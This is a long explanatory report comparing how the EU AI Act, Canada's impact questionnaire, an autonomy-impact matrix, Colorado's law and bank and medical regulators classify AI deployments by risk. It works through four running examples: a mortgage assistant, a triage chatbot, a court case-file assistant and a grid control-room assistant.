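The European Commission reads the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. A system has to meet one of the four conditions to be exempt, and it is not enough for the provider to argue that the system is harmless. A system that meets one may be exempt even if some risk remains.

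The condition on past decisions gives AI the largest role, since its comparison may lead a person to change a finished assessment. The Commission therefore expects the person's review to be "meaningful and comprehensive". A teacher who clicks "accept" on a list of flagged grades would not meet that standard. The system must also explain each discrepancy it flags.

None of the exemptions applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their finances, health, reliability or behaviour. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but predicting or judging something about them is. A customs system that rates a shipment's risk from its route and contents does not profile anyone.

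The person profiled need not be the person the decision affects. The draft describes a tool that looks for unusual decisions in a company's hiring process. The tool might meet the condition on past patterns, but it is high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

Language models make this rule easy to break by accident. A bank might ask a model to list the regular payments on an applicant's statements, which is close to clerical work. If someone adds "and note any signs of unreliability" to the instructions, the model also evaluates the applicant.

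The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies. Before release, it must record the system's purpose, the listed use, the exemption condition it relies on, and why the system does not profile people. It must also register the system in an EU database, where a bank or hospital can look it up before buying. Authorities can overrule the provider's decision and fine providers that misclassify a system to avoid the rules.

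### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, an organisation that only uses AI takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The European Commission notes that this last condition includes general-purpose systems.

Suppose a bank licenses an office assistant whose provider clearly rules out using it for credit decisions, and the bank's staff then build a template that reads payslips and drafts mortgage decisions. The bank has changed the assistant's purpose, so it is now the provider of a high-risk system. It must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, even though it did not build the model and may know little about how the developer trained it.

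If the assistant's provider had instead advertised it for every task in a bank, the system would already have been high-risk under paragraph 12, and the original provider would have had those duties. The wording of a brochure can therefore determine which company has them. A bank should read the provider's exclusions before it builds anything, and ask the provider to confirm them in writing.

It is less clear when informal use becomes a change of purpose. A bank that issues an official template has clearly changed the assistant's purpose. A single loan officer who pastes a payslip into a chat window probably has not, although the applicant faces a similar risk. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

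### The mortgage assistant

The mortgage assistant is high-risk because Annex III covers systems that evaluate whether a person is creditworthy. The European Commission takes "creditworthy" to mean able and willing to pay, and the draft names mortgages among the services concerned. The assistant also profiles applicants by evaluating their finances from their personal data, so no exemption is available.

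A version that assesses only companies is not high-risk. This holds even when the bank checks the finances of an owner who guarantees the company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. The legal distinction is clear, but it is a less convincing measure of harm, since an owner who guarantees a loan can also lose a house.

Self-employed people are harder to classify. The Commission counts a sole trader as a natural person, but it excludes from the high-risk category a system that scores an unincorporated business from business data alone. For a plumber who trades under their own name, the business's income is also the household's income. A bank that lends to such customers would be safer treating its system as high-risk.

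The entry does not cover several related uses, such as valuing the house, handling complaints, or helping applicants fill in the form. It does not cover travel loans either, although it does cover a system that handles both travel loans and mortgages.

Fraud detection has its own exception. A tool whose main purpose is to spot forged payslips is not high-risk, even if its output later feeds into the credit assessment. This is hard to reconcile with the rule on linked components. An applicant whom the tool wrongly flags as a forger may be refused credit, just like one whose income the model misread.

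### The triage chatbot

The triage chatbot could be high-risk by either route. If it is a medical device whose class requires outside assessment, Article 6(1) applies. Otherwise it may fall under Annex III's entry on emergency calls and emergency patient triage. The draft's examples include a chatbot that judges the severity and urgency of messages to a mental health crisis service. A chatbot that tells patients how urgently to seek care does much the same for physical symptoms, so it is probably high-risk. An exemption is unlikely because the chatbot evaluates each patient's health.

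The draft has no example of a chatbot that gives general health information, but it excludes chatbots that explain court procedures or university admission rules to the public. By analogy, a chatbot that explains what a stroke is, or when the vaccination clinic opens, should be outside the high-risk class.

Patients do not stick to general questions. If someone types that their left arm has gone numb and the chatbot tells them to wait until Monday, it has performed triage, even if its instructions limit it to general questions. A provider that wants to stay outside the high-risk class would need to build that limit into the system, for example by having it answer every description of symptoms with the same message and a nurse's phone number.

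### The case-file assistant

Annex III covers systems that help a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case, so a system can be high-risk even if it doesn't recommend a ruling. The European Commission excludes software that transcribes hearings, but warns that this could change if AI then summarises the transcript or selects the key arguments. The case-file assistant does this with the written file, so it is probably high-risk. It is unlikely to qualify as merely preparatory, because what it leaves out affects how the judge understands the facts.

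A tool that searches for rulings by keyword or area of law is not high-risk, but one that reads the facts of a case and suggests which precedents apply is. A judge can make both kinds of request to the same language model, so to keep it out of the high-risk category, the court would have to restrict what the tool can do as well as how its manual describes it.

The draft is less convincing on timelines. It excludes a system that reconstructs a timeline of events from the evidence, on the ground that the system only organises material. But a timeline, like a summary, can leave out the fact that a witness withdrew a statement, and a judge would be no more likely to notice.

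The same case-file assistant is outside this entry when a party's lawyer uses it, because the lawyer does not act for the court. A court could also reduce its obligations by having the judge write first. The draft exempts a system that reads a decision the judge has already drafted and points out factual questions it leaves unaddressed, as long as the system does not suggest the answers.

### The control-room assistant

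For electricity, Annex III covers AI used as a safety component in running the supply. The European Commission adds that the operator must be one its government has identified as critical under a separate EU directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk at a national grid company but not at a small local one.

A system that shuts equipment down when conditions become dangerous is high-risk because it directly protects the grid, while a system that forecasts demand is not, because it serves efficiency. The control-room assistant is somewhere between the two, and the draft's examples support classifying it either way.

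One example of a high-risk system detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load, stability or shutdown. An example of a system that is not high-risk also detects anomalies, and warns the control centre of a coming outage so that the operator can switch loads. The assistant fits both descriptions.

The Commission excludes the warning system because it is only one precaution among several and because a false warning does not cause an outage. This reasoning leaves out missed warnings, such as the overheating transformer's alarm that the assistant obscured by labelling it "sensor fault". In its chapter on products, the Commission counts missed detections as failures that can make something a safety component, but in its chapter on infrastructure it considers only whether a system has a protective function.

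Backup systems count in classifying infrastructure uses, an exception to the general approach of ignoring safeguards. If automatic relays would disconnect the overheating transformer anyway, the utility has a good argument that the assistant is not a safety component. The unranked alarm log on the second screen is weaker support because it helps only if somebody reads it. Until the final guidelines resolve the conflict, the utility would do well to treat the assistant as high-risk.

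### Dates and existing systems

The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The 2026 amendment moved the date for uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

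Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A system that meets the official standards is presumed to comply with the Act. Until those standards are available, providers have to work out for themselves how to comply. According to the European Parliament, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

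Because the two dates differ, the triage chatbot's provider has eight months longer to comply if the chatbot is classed as high-risk as a medical device than if it is classed as high-risk under the entry on emergency triage. The existing law on medical devices applies to it in the meantime.

Systems already on the market before a cut-off date need to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The European Commission gives the cut-off as 2 August 2026 in one part of the draft and as the day the high-risk rules begin to apply in another. For Annex III these dates are now 16 months apart, so a bank that launches an assistant in 2027 should check the amended Article 111 before relying on this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities, which would normally include the court's assistant, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

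The protection may not last long for systems built on language models, because providers replace models often and a new model could count as a significant change in design. The draft does not settle whether it would.

### The case for and against a list

A closed list sorts risks crudely. Annex III covers a mortgage assistant at one small branch but not a travel-loan system that refuses people across the country. Once a use is on the list, its class does not depend on how many people it affects or how easily a decision can be reversed, although the Commission must consider both before adding a use. A dangerous use that nobody foresaw stays off the list until the Commission adds it, which could take a long time even with the yearly review the Act requires.

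Self-assessment adds a conflict of interest, because a provider that assigns its own product a low risk class avoids most of the compliance work. The Act's checks are weakest when a provider decides that its system is not on the list, because it then registers nothing, whereas a provider that claims an exemption must register its system. The draft makes this harder to police by treating legal search tools as outside the list in one passage and as listed but exempt in another. A provider of such a tool could reasonably choose the first reading and leave it out of the database.

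The advantage of a list is that a bank can find out whether a use is likely to count as high-risk before it buys or builds anything, and the answer should be the same in every member state. A score based on severity, reversibility and reach would reflect the actual harm more closely. But two assessors could score the same chatbot differently, and a provider would have more room to argue that a human reviewer or a low error rate makes its product safe enough.

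The list provides this predictability well for consumer credit, where the entry is specific and the profiling rule leaves few ways to avoid the high-risk label, but poorly for control rooms, where two of the Commission's own examples lead to opposite answers. The timetable has not helped either. *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a commentary by the law firm William Fry, notes that the guidance came out in the same week that the rules it explains were postponed.

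For an assessor, the legal class is best treated as a minimum. A "high-risk" result brings duties that the organisation cannot waive, but "not high-risk" may mean only that the operator is too small to be critical or that the borrower is a company. If the final guidelines leave the control-room assistant outside the class, the utility still needs to find out how often the assistant makes an alarm hard to notice.

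## Tests and scores that separate low, medium and high risk

The EU's list puts every consumer mortgage assistant in the same class, whether it serves one branch or a whole country. Other methods grade each deployment separately, such as a Canadian questionnaire that adds up points and a matrix designed for language models that combines autonomy with impact. A Colorado law applies once a system's output materially influences a decision. These methods can classify the same system differently, mainly because they treat human review differently.

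### Canada's points system

Canadian federal departments have to complete a questionnaire about any system that makes or supports administrative decisions. The questionnaire's 65 risk questions cover six areas and are worth up to 169 points, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026.

| Area | Examples of what the questions cover | Maximum points | Share of total |
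|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Effects on disadvantaged groups | 22 | 13% |
| System | What it can do and who built it | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | The type of decision | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | Rights, health, income, reversibility | 52 | 31% |
| Data | Personal information, security classification | 55 | 33% |

The total, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Level I (little or no impact) goes up to 25%, Level II (moderate) to 50%, Level III (high) to 75% and Level IV (very high) to 100%. The level sets some of the department's duties, including the type of peer review and how much people must be involved in the decisions.

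Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, such as consultation, data quality, privacy and appeals. A department may deduct 15% from its raw risk score only if it earns at least 80% of these points, or 62 of the 77.

Suppose a project has a raw score of 90:

- without the deduction: 90 / 169 = 53%, which is Level III
- with the deduction: (90 × 0.85) / 169 = 76.5 / 169 = 45%, which is Level II

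A single mitigation point can therefore change the level, because a department with 61 points stays at Level III. The deduction does not change the level for scores further from a boundary. For example, a project with a raw score of 110 stays at Level III because the deduction only lowers its score from 65% to 55%. Around the middle boundary, the deduction changes the level for raw scores from about 86 to 99.

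The mitigation score is also weak evidence of how well the safeguards work, because it comes from the department's own answers. Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 points, so a department could qualify for the deduction without earning any consultation points. It would still have to consult its lawyers, which is a separate requirement at every level.

Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, and they publish the final result. They must also review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

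### Unknown answers and unequal weights

Under the instructions, a department that does not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it means that not knowing the answer lowers the score. If nobody has looked into six points' worth of risks in the project with 90 points, it scores 84, or just under 50%, and drops to Level II without any safeguards.

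The rule makes some sense for the early assessment, when many design choices are still open and the department will have to answer again later. But the instructions do not limit it to that stage. A department that buys a language model may never learn some of the answers because the provider may not disclose them.

It is safer to calculate the score twice, first with the lowest option for each unknown answer and then with the highest. If both results fall in the same risk level, the missing answers do not affect the classification. If they fall in different levels, the department knows which questions to ask the provider before signing a contract.

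The weights affect the risk level even when every answer is known. A system with the maximum scores for impact and type of decision, and no other points, would get 60 of 169 points, or 36%. This would put it at only Level II, even though its answers would describe the worst effects on people that the questionnaire can record. A real system would almost certainly get points in other areas, but the example shows that low scores for data can offset high scores for severe harm.

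Two projects with the same total can also be very different. Suppose one gets 45 points for impact and 15 for data, another gets 15 for impact and 45 for data, and both get 30 in the remaining areas. Both score 90 and reach Level III. If the government halved the weight of the data questions, the first would rise to 58% and the second would fall to 48%, which is Level II. The second project's level therefore depends on a judgement about how much data risks should count.

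### Autonomy against impact

The matrix that Otten and colleagues proposed in February 2026 has two axes and assigns no points. The horizontal axis is their autonomy scale, which runs from level 0 to level 3 (no human oversight). The vertical axis is impact, or how severe the consequences are if the output is wrong. Low impact means minimal or reversible consequences. At medium impact, mistakes can spread into later steps, and at high impact they can severely damage safety, reliability or legal compliance.

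Each combination has one of four risk levels: minimal, low, medium or high. Otten and colleagues borrow the idea from safety standards for cars and electrical equipment, where a danger's rating depends on its severity, how well people can control it, and how often they are exposed to it. Impact corresponds to severity, and autonomy corresponds to control.

The matrix was designed for engineering work and includes only two examples, the low-risk requirements checker (level 1, medium impact) and the high-risk legal tool (level 3, high impact). The placements below are inferences from its written definitions. All four deployments have high impact, because a mistake can make someone lose their home, health or liberty, or cause a long power cut.

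| Deployment | Medium-risk version | Single change that makes it high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage assistant | A loan officer checks and signs every draft | The system sends letters without a signature |
| Triage chatbot | A nurse approves the advice before the patient sees it | The advice goes straight to the patient |
| Case-file assistant, in bail cases | The judge also reads the file | The judge reads only the summary |
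| Control-room assistant | The operator can see the unranked alarm log | The utility removes the log from the second screen |

In each case the model stays the same, but the change removes someone's chance to catch a mistake. Two of the changes would be easy to miss, because a judge can stop reading files without any change to the software, and a utility might clear a second screen just to make room for something else.

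The control-room assistant's placement is the least certain. It produces its ranking at level 2, with a person watching, and the definitions of medium and high risk overlap for level 2 systems with high impact. The clearest difference is that a person can still validate the output at medium risk. An operator who can see the full log can do this, at least when the night is quiet.

The matrix leaves out the number of people affected. Otten and colleagues treat exposure as a matter of how widely an organisation uses a model and give it no axis. A triage chatbot that handles 30 conversations a day therefore falls in the same cell as one that handles 30,000. The matrix also does not account for how thorough human review is. A loan officer who approves 200 drafts an hour counts the same as one who reopens every tax return, unless the assessor checks what the officers do and moves the system to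 a higher autonomy level.

Even so, the matrix suits a first meeting about a proposed use because it takes minutes and requires people to say who will check the output. Otten and colleagues note that they still have to validate it and that it does not measure how mature an application is.

### Colorado's change of test

Colorado has used two different tests in two years. Its 2024 law covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in making one, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). A consequential decision is one that materially affects a person's access to things such as credit, care, housing or work.

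Colorado's 2024 AI Act never took effect. The AI company xAI challenged it in court in April 2026, then joined the state's attorney general in asking to halt enforcement. A federal court agreed on 27 April, according to the National Law Review. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* says the new law dropped requirements including mandatory impact assessments, risk-management programmes and the duty of reasonable care.

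According to the National Law Review, the replacement is likely to make many of xAI's claims moot because it removes the algorithmic discrimination duties at the centre of the case. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, still described the litigation as continuing in early October.

The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, it applies to technology that processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision. An output materially influences a decision if it meets both of these conditions:

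1. It is a more than minimal factor in the decision. The law's term is "non-de minimis".
2. It affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending.

Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count. The decision must also concern education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, or essential government services and benefits.

The list does not include courts or power grids, so the law probably does not cover the case-file and control-room assistants, however much they influence people. Most of the law also does not apply to health providers and insurers covered by the federal health privacy law, or to medical devices overseen by the US Food and Drug Administration. A Colorado hospital's triage chatbot would therefore be exempt from most of the duties, although the hospital would have to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies.

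The law excludes tools that a person uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. When the mortgage assistant drafts a refusal with reasons, it also recommends refusing the loan. Under the law, a recommendation is one of the outputs through which a tool can influence a decision, so a bank would have a weak argument that its assistant only drafts. A tool that put the applicant's income in a table, with no view on the loan, would fit the exclusion much better.

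General-purpose chatbots have a separate exclusion, which applies only if nobody markets, configures or intends the chatbot for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids using it for them. As in the EU's draft guidelines, a ban in the usage policy is not enough if advertising promotes the chatbot for such decisions.

If the mortgage assistant is covered, the bank must tell applicants that it uses the system. If it refuses an application, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what role the system played. The applicant can then ask to correct wrong data and, as far as is commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the decision. These rules do not require the bank to estimate beforehand how often the assistant will be wrong. The replacement shifted the focus from assessing a system before use to explaining its decisions afterwards, which helps applicants who notice a mistake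 and pursue it.

### How much influence is material

The attorney general must adopt rules before the law takes effect and may use them to clarify "materially influence". In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) put forward two standards.

Under Standard 1, an output is a minimal factor only if its effect on the outcome is trifling, trivial or incidental. It does not become minimal just because other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, an output is minimal if it is not a substantial factor, and it may be minimal if independent information played a significantly larger role.

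According to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, an analysis of the proposal that preceded the law, "materially influence" would likely be a higher bar than the 2024 law's "substantial factor". Standard 2 uses the old phrase to explain the new one, but it also compares the output with the rest of the evidence, so it does not restore the old test.

Both standards presume that a system's output materially influenced a decision if the output is something like a score or recommendation about a person, the decision-maker reviews it, and the decision is consistent with it. The bank can present evidence to the contrary, and the standards differ in practice on this point.

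Suppose a loan officer refuses a mortgage after the assistant also drafted a refusal. Under Standard 1, the bank's best evidence would be a note showing that the officer reached a view before seeing the draft. Under Standard 2, the officer can read the draft first, but the bank then has to show that the officer had the knowledge and authority to decide, that the officer also analysed substantial other information, such as the tax returns, and that this information was consistent with a refusal.

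Standard 1 is the better test of influence because automation bias may lead an officer who opens the tax return expecting a refusal to find reasons for one. Standard 2 is easier to apply in a busy office, and it encourages banks to employ reviewers who know the subject and can overrule the system.

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) reports that an interim draft of 6 October adopted Standard 2 and kept the presumption. The Chamber, a business lobby, welcomes the choice of standard but objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation.

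Agreement alone is weak evidence that a model influenced a loan officer. If each decides 95 of 100 files correctly, working separately and making unrelated mistakes, they will still agree on about 90. Disagreement is also weak evidence that the officer decided independently, since an officer who sees a draft refusal may approve a smaller loan than they otherwise would have.

A presumption still makes sense because only the bank has the records. An applicant cannot know what the officer read or in which order. Without a presumption, a bank that kept no notes would be in a stronger position than one that kept honest ones. At the October hearing, the privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy groups urged the state to strengthen the rules. No final version seems to have come out by early December.

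### Tests in California, Washington and Seoul

California's rules have a much higher threshold than Colorado's, and both take effect on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). California's apply only when a system substantially replaces human decision-making. A system does not meet this threshold if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

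Those conditions are close to the evidence a bank would need under Colorado's Standard 2. Having a competent loan officer with real authority would exempt the mortgage assistant from California's rules. In Colorado, it would only give the bank an argument, which the bank may have to prove for each refusal. Colorado also covers small lenders, while California exempts companies below certain thresholds for revenue and data use.

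In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget gave US federal agencies a different test in memorandum M-25-21. A use is high-impact when the model's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This test requires more influence than Colorado's does, but the model need not fully replace a person. An agency that gives a model's recommendation a third of the weight in a benefits decision could argue that the recommendation is not a principal basis, although a third would clearly be enough under Colorado's Standard 1.

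South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the EU's approach. It classes a system as high-impact if the system is used in a listed area and may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights. The listed areas include energy supply, health care and loan screening, which correspond to three of the four running cases. The second condition requires judgement, and a company that is unsure can ask the science ministry to confirm the classification.

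### One mortgage assistant, three methods

A bank can use Canada's questionnaire, which the government publishes under an open licence. Suppose the mortgage assistant has a raw score of 90 and 61 mitigation points, a loan officer signs each draft after a quick look, and the bank operates in Colorado. The assistant starts at Level III in the Canadian system, at medium risk in the matrix, and covered by Colorado's law. The table shows how three changes would affect these results.

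| Change | Canada's score | Matrix | Colorado, under Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank earns one more mitigation point by improving its appeals process | Falls to Level II | Stays medium | Still covered |
| Officers lose the authority to change drafts | Probably moves by a few points at most | Rises to high | Still covered, with a weaker defence |
| Officers analyse every file in full before deciding | Probably moves by a few points at most | Stays medium | May fall outside the law |

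The better appeals process matters only in Canada's system, because the other two methods don't count safeguards that come after the decision. The process may help some applicants, but a one-point improvement hardly justifies a lower risk class.

The loss of authority is the most dangerous of the three changes, but only the matrix raises the risk level in response. The questionnaire spreads its points over many features of a project, so a single change rarely changes the total much. Colorado's law has no higher class to move the assistant into.

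Full review of every file should prevent many wrongful refusals. The matrix does not lower the risk rating for this review, because the officer already had the final say. Colorado's law may give the review too much weight, since it could release the bank from its duties to applicants because of a review that might become careless within a year.

The matrix gives the most sensible results here for choosing how much testing a use needs. The Canadian questionnaire's questions are more valuable than its total score, because they make a team consider things a two-axis grid leaves out, such as reversibility and data quality. Colorado's test determines whether an applicant is owed an explanation. It was not designed to rank dangers, so a bank should not read "not covered" as "low risk".

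### Defending a cut-off

The Government of Canada explains its weights only briefly. Each question's value depends on how much risk it introduces or mitigates, and the government consulted public institutions, academics and civil society. The weights are therefore informed judgements, and the explanation doesn't show why data is worth 55 points and impact 52, or why Level III begins above 50% rather than above 45%.

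Defenders of such numbers usually argue that a rule has to draw the line somewhere, as a speed limit does. A published formula treats similar projects alike, and a department cannot quietly change it to favour one project. Outsiders can also repeat the arithmetic and object to a particular answer, which is harder when an official has just judged a system to be "moderate".

This defence is stronger when crossing the line changes little. Some duties apply at all four of Canada's levels, including testing, monitoring and a way to challenge decisions, so a project just below a boundary still has to meet them. Colorado's single threshold matters more, because a system just below it has no duties under the law.

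An organisation that uses a score can reduce the problem by recording how far the result is from the nearest boundary and whether reasonable changes to the weights would move it into another level. The project with 45 points for data would fail that check. When a result is this fragile, the organisation should apply the duties of the higher level, unless they are very expensive and the possible harm is easy to reverse.

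### What "medium risk" means

These methods do not share a definition of "medium". The nearest term in Canada's system is "moderate", the second of four levels, while medium is the third of four in the matrix. Colorado has no middle category, and neither do the high-impact tests in Washington and Seoul. A supplier that describes its product as "medium risk" therefore conveys very little about the risk unless it names the method.

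A risk label is most useful as shorthand for the checks a use requires. For minimal-risk uses, Otten and colleagues require only normal quality management and a person who checks that the output is plausible. Low-risk uses call for continuous monitoring. At medium risk, the organisation must validate the system before deployment, and a person must confirm that its outputs are correct. High-risk uses also need a fallback for when the system fails, technical limits on what it can do, and a structured safety argument like those engineers prepare for dangerous machinery.

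A system at medium risk in this sense can still cause serious harm. A wrongful refusal by the mortgage assistant can cost a family its home, but the assistant is at medium risk because a loan officer checks its draft before it reaches the applicant. If that check stops working, the assistant becomes high risk but is still labelled medium. A medium rating should therefore specify the person or safeguard it depends on, and the organisation should test that safeguard as carefully as it tests the model.

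## What bank, health, court and infrastructure authorities ask

Canada's questionnaire and Colorado's law each apply one test to many kinds of decision. Banks, hospitals, courts and utilities also answer to authorities in their own sectors, which ask different questions. Bank supervisors ask how much a bank depends on a model. Medical regulators look at how ill the patient is and what the software's information is used for. Guidance for judges mostly separates the tasks a judge may hand over to AI from those a judge should keep. For infrastructure, the main concern is whether equipment stays safe when the AI fails.

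### US banks and the materiality of a model

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2, which replaced guidance from 2011. It scales the checks on a model to the model's materiality, which depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, and a bank can measure it, for example, by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for. A model that helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement or manage its financial risks is generally more material than one that does neither.

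A model that forecasts how many customers will visit a branch is probably immaterial. The bank might only list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. A credit scorecard used for billions of dollars of mortgages needs much more scrutiny. The bank would normally validate it before first use and later compare its predictions with what borrowers did. Experts would also challenge it, and they need enough independence to be objective and enough standing to force changes.

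Materiality mainly reflects a model's importance to the bank. The agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and their examples include financial losses and errors in financial statements. An applicant who is wrongly refused a mortgage may lose a house, even though the bank loses only some interest. A model for a small loan programme could therefore be nearly immaterial and still do serious harm. Other laws protect applicants, including those against discrimination in lending, but a bank that ranks its models by portfolio size alone would overlook this harm.

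### The gap for language models

SR 26-2 does not cover generative or agentic AI, which a footnote describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies give banks one sentence of direction on tools outside its scope, saying that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves bankers to resolve many of the concerns about AI on their own.

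The exclusion can leave part of a single lending process outside the guidance. Suppose a language model reads an applicant's payslips and passes the income figure to an ordinary credit scorecard. The guidance covers the scorecard but not the language model, although a misread payslip can cause the same wrongful refusal as a faulty scorecard. The guidance does treat the quality of a model's inputs as part of its risk, so a bank that validates the scorecard properly should also check the income figures, which indirectly tests the language model. If the language model drafts the whole decision without a scorecard, this indirect check no longer takes place.

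SR 26-2 is not enforceable even for traditional models, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies can still act against a bank if its poor model management breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, wrote in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that banking agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The request does not seem to have appeared by early December, but PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that questions about AI had become part of routine bank examinations.

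OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), published on 4 November, is a framework for its examiners that mainly concerns generative and agentic AI. "Super Intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI in general. Under the framework, a bank may classify a use by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank transfers to the system, and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

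Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists further factors, including reversibility, the effect on customers, the sensitivity of the data and the breadth of the system's permissions. The framework also distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves an output before anyone uses it, from a person "on the loop", who watches the system and can intervene in practice. The choice between them may depend on the volume of cases as well as the stakes, which is sensible, because a loan officer can't properly review thousands of drafts a day.

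These questions suit a mortgage assistant better than materiality does because they include the customer. But the framework sets no expectations for banks, and banks do not have to assess themselves with it. Its value to a bank is that it previews what an examiner may ask. It also comes from only one supervisor. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*), and their umbrella group published its own questions and risk tiers for examiners in September.

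### Singapore's three dimensions

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued AI guidelines on 7 October 2026. They cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative models and agents, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. Institutions have until 7 October 2027 to meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems, and another year to meet those on controls and staff capabilities.

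Under the draft guidelines that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued in November 2025, an institution assesses the impact, complexity and reliance involved in a use of AI, then applies controls in proportion (Rahmat Lim, *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*). Impact is the harm a failure could do to customers or the institution, complexity is how hard the AI is to understand and predict, and reliance is how far a decision depends on it. The final guidelines keep the principle of proportion. MAS leaves institutions to work out how best to meet them given the nature and scale of their AI use (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*).

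The table applies the draft's three dimensions to two versions of the mortgage assistant and to a simpler tool. The ratings are illustrative.

| Use | Impact | Complexity | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant drafts, and an officer rechecks the tax return | High | High | Medium |
| The assistant sends refusals without a signature | High | High | High |
| A fixed rule refuses anyone who has been in a job for less than six months | High | Low | High |

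Singapore and the OCC could disagree about the last row. Singapore's draft counts complexity, so the fixed rule might get a lower overall rating than the assistant, while the OCC's approach would not rate it lower for being simple. Complexity matters for testing, because anyone can read the fixed rule and predict what it will do, and nobody can do this with a language model. But it doesn't measure the harm to a person the system wrongly refuses, so a bank that averages its ratings for impact, complexity and reliance could give a low rating to a crude rule that refuses thousands of people. It would be better to set the level by impact and reliance, and to use complexity to decide which tests to run.

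Under the new guidelines, financial institutions also remain accountable for AI that third parties develop or operate for them, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports. A Singaporean bank therefore could not blame its model's developer for a misread payslip. The guidelines also apply to AI agents, but according to Tan, MAS will consult in 2027 on what extra guidance agents need.

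### The medical software table

Medical regulators have graded software by its use for longer than most other regulators. In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published a two-way table for grading software in *Software as a Medical Device*. The table covers software that is itself a medical device, such as a program that analyses scans, but not software that runs inside a machine.

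| Patient's condition | Information used to treat or diagnose | Information that drives clinical management | Information that informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV has the greatest impact on patients and category I the least. A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to prevent death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration. Information "drives" management when it guides the next step, as triage does. It only "informs" management when it adds to what a clinician knows without prompting immediate action.

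Software that analyses brain scans to decide how to treat a stroke is in category IV. If the software only flags which scans a specialist should read first, it drives management and is in category III. A tool that collects background reading on strokes for the same specialist is in category II. The condition is the same, but the clinician has more opportunity to catch an error in each case than in the one before.

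The IMDRF also considered who uses the software. If lay people use it for a serious condition without help from a professional, the condition counts as critical, which moves the software up one category in every column. Many general risk scales have no such rule, though it matters a great deal for chatbots that advise patients directly.

The table classifies the severity of a possible mistake. It does not include how often the software is wrong or how many people use it, so manufacturers still have to show separately that mistakes are rare enough. The IMDRF's categories are also not legal classes. For example, a category III product is not automatically a Class III device under US law, which has its own three device classes.

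### Where the FDA draws its line

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first has to decide whether software is a medical device at all. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some software that supports clinical decisions. The software must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests and similar equipment.
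2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It gives a health professional support or recommendations on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
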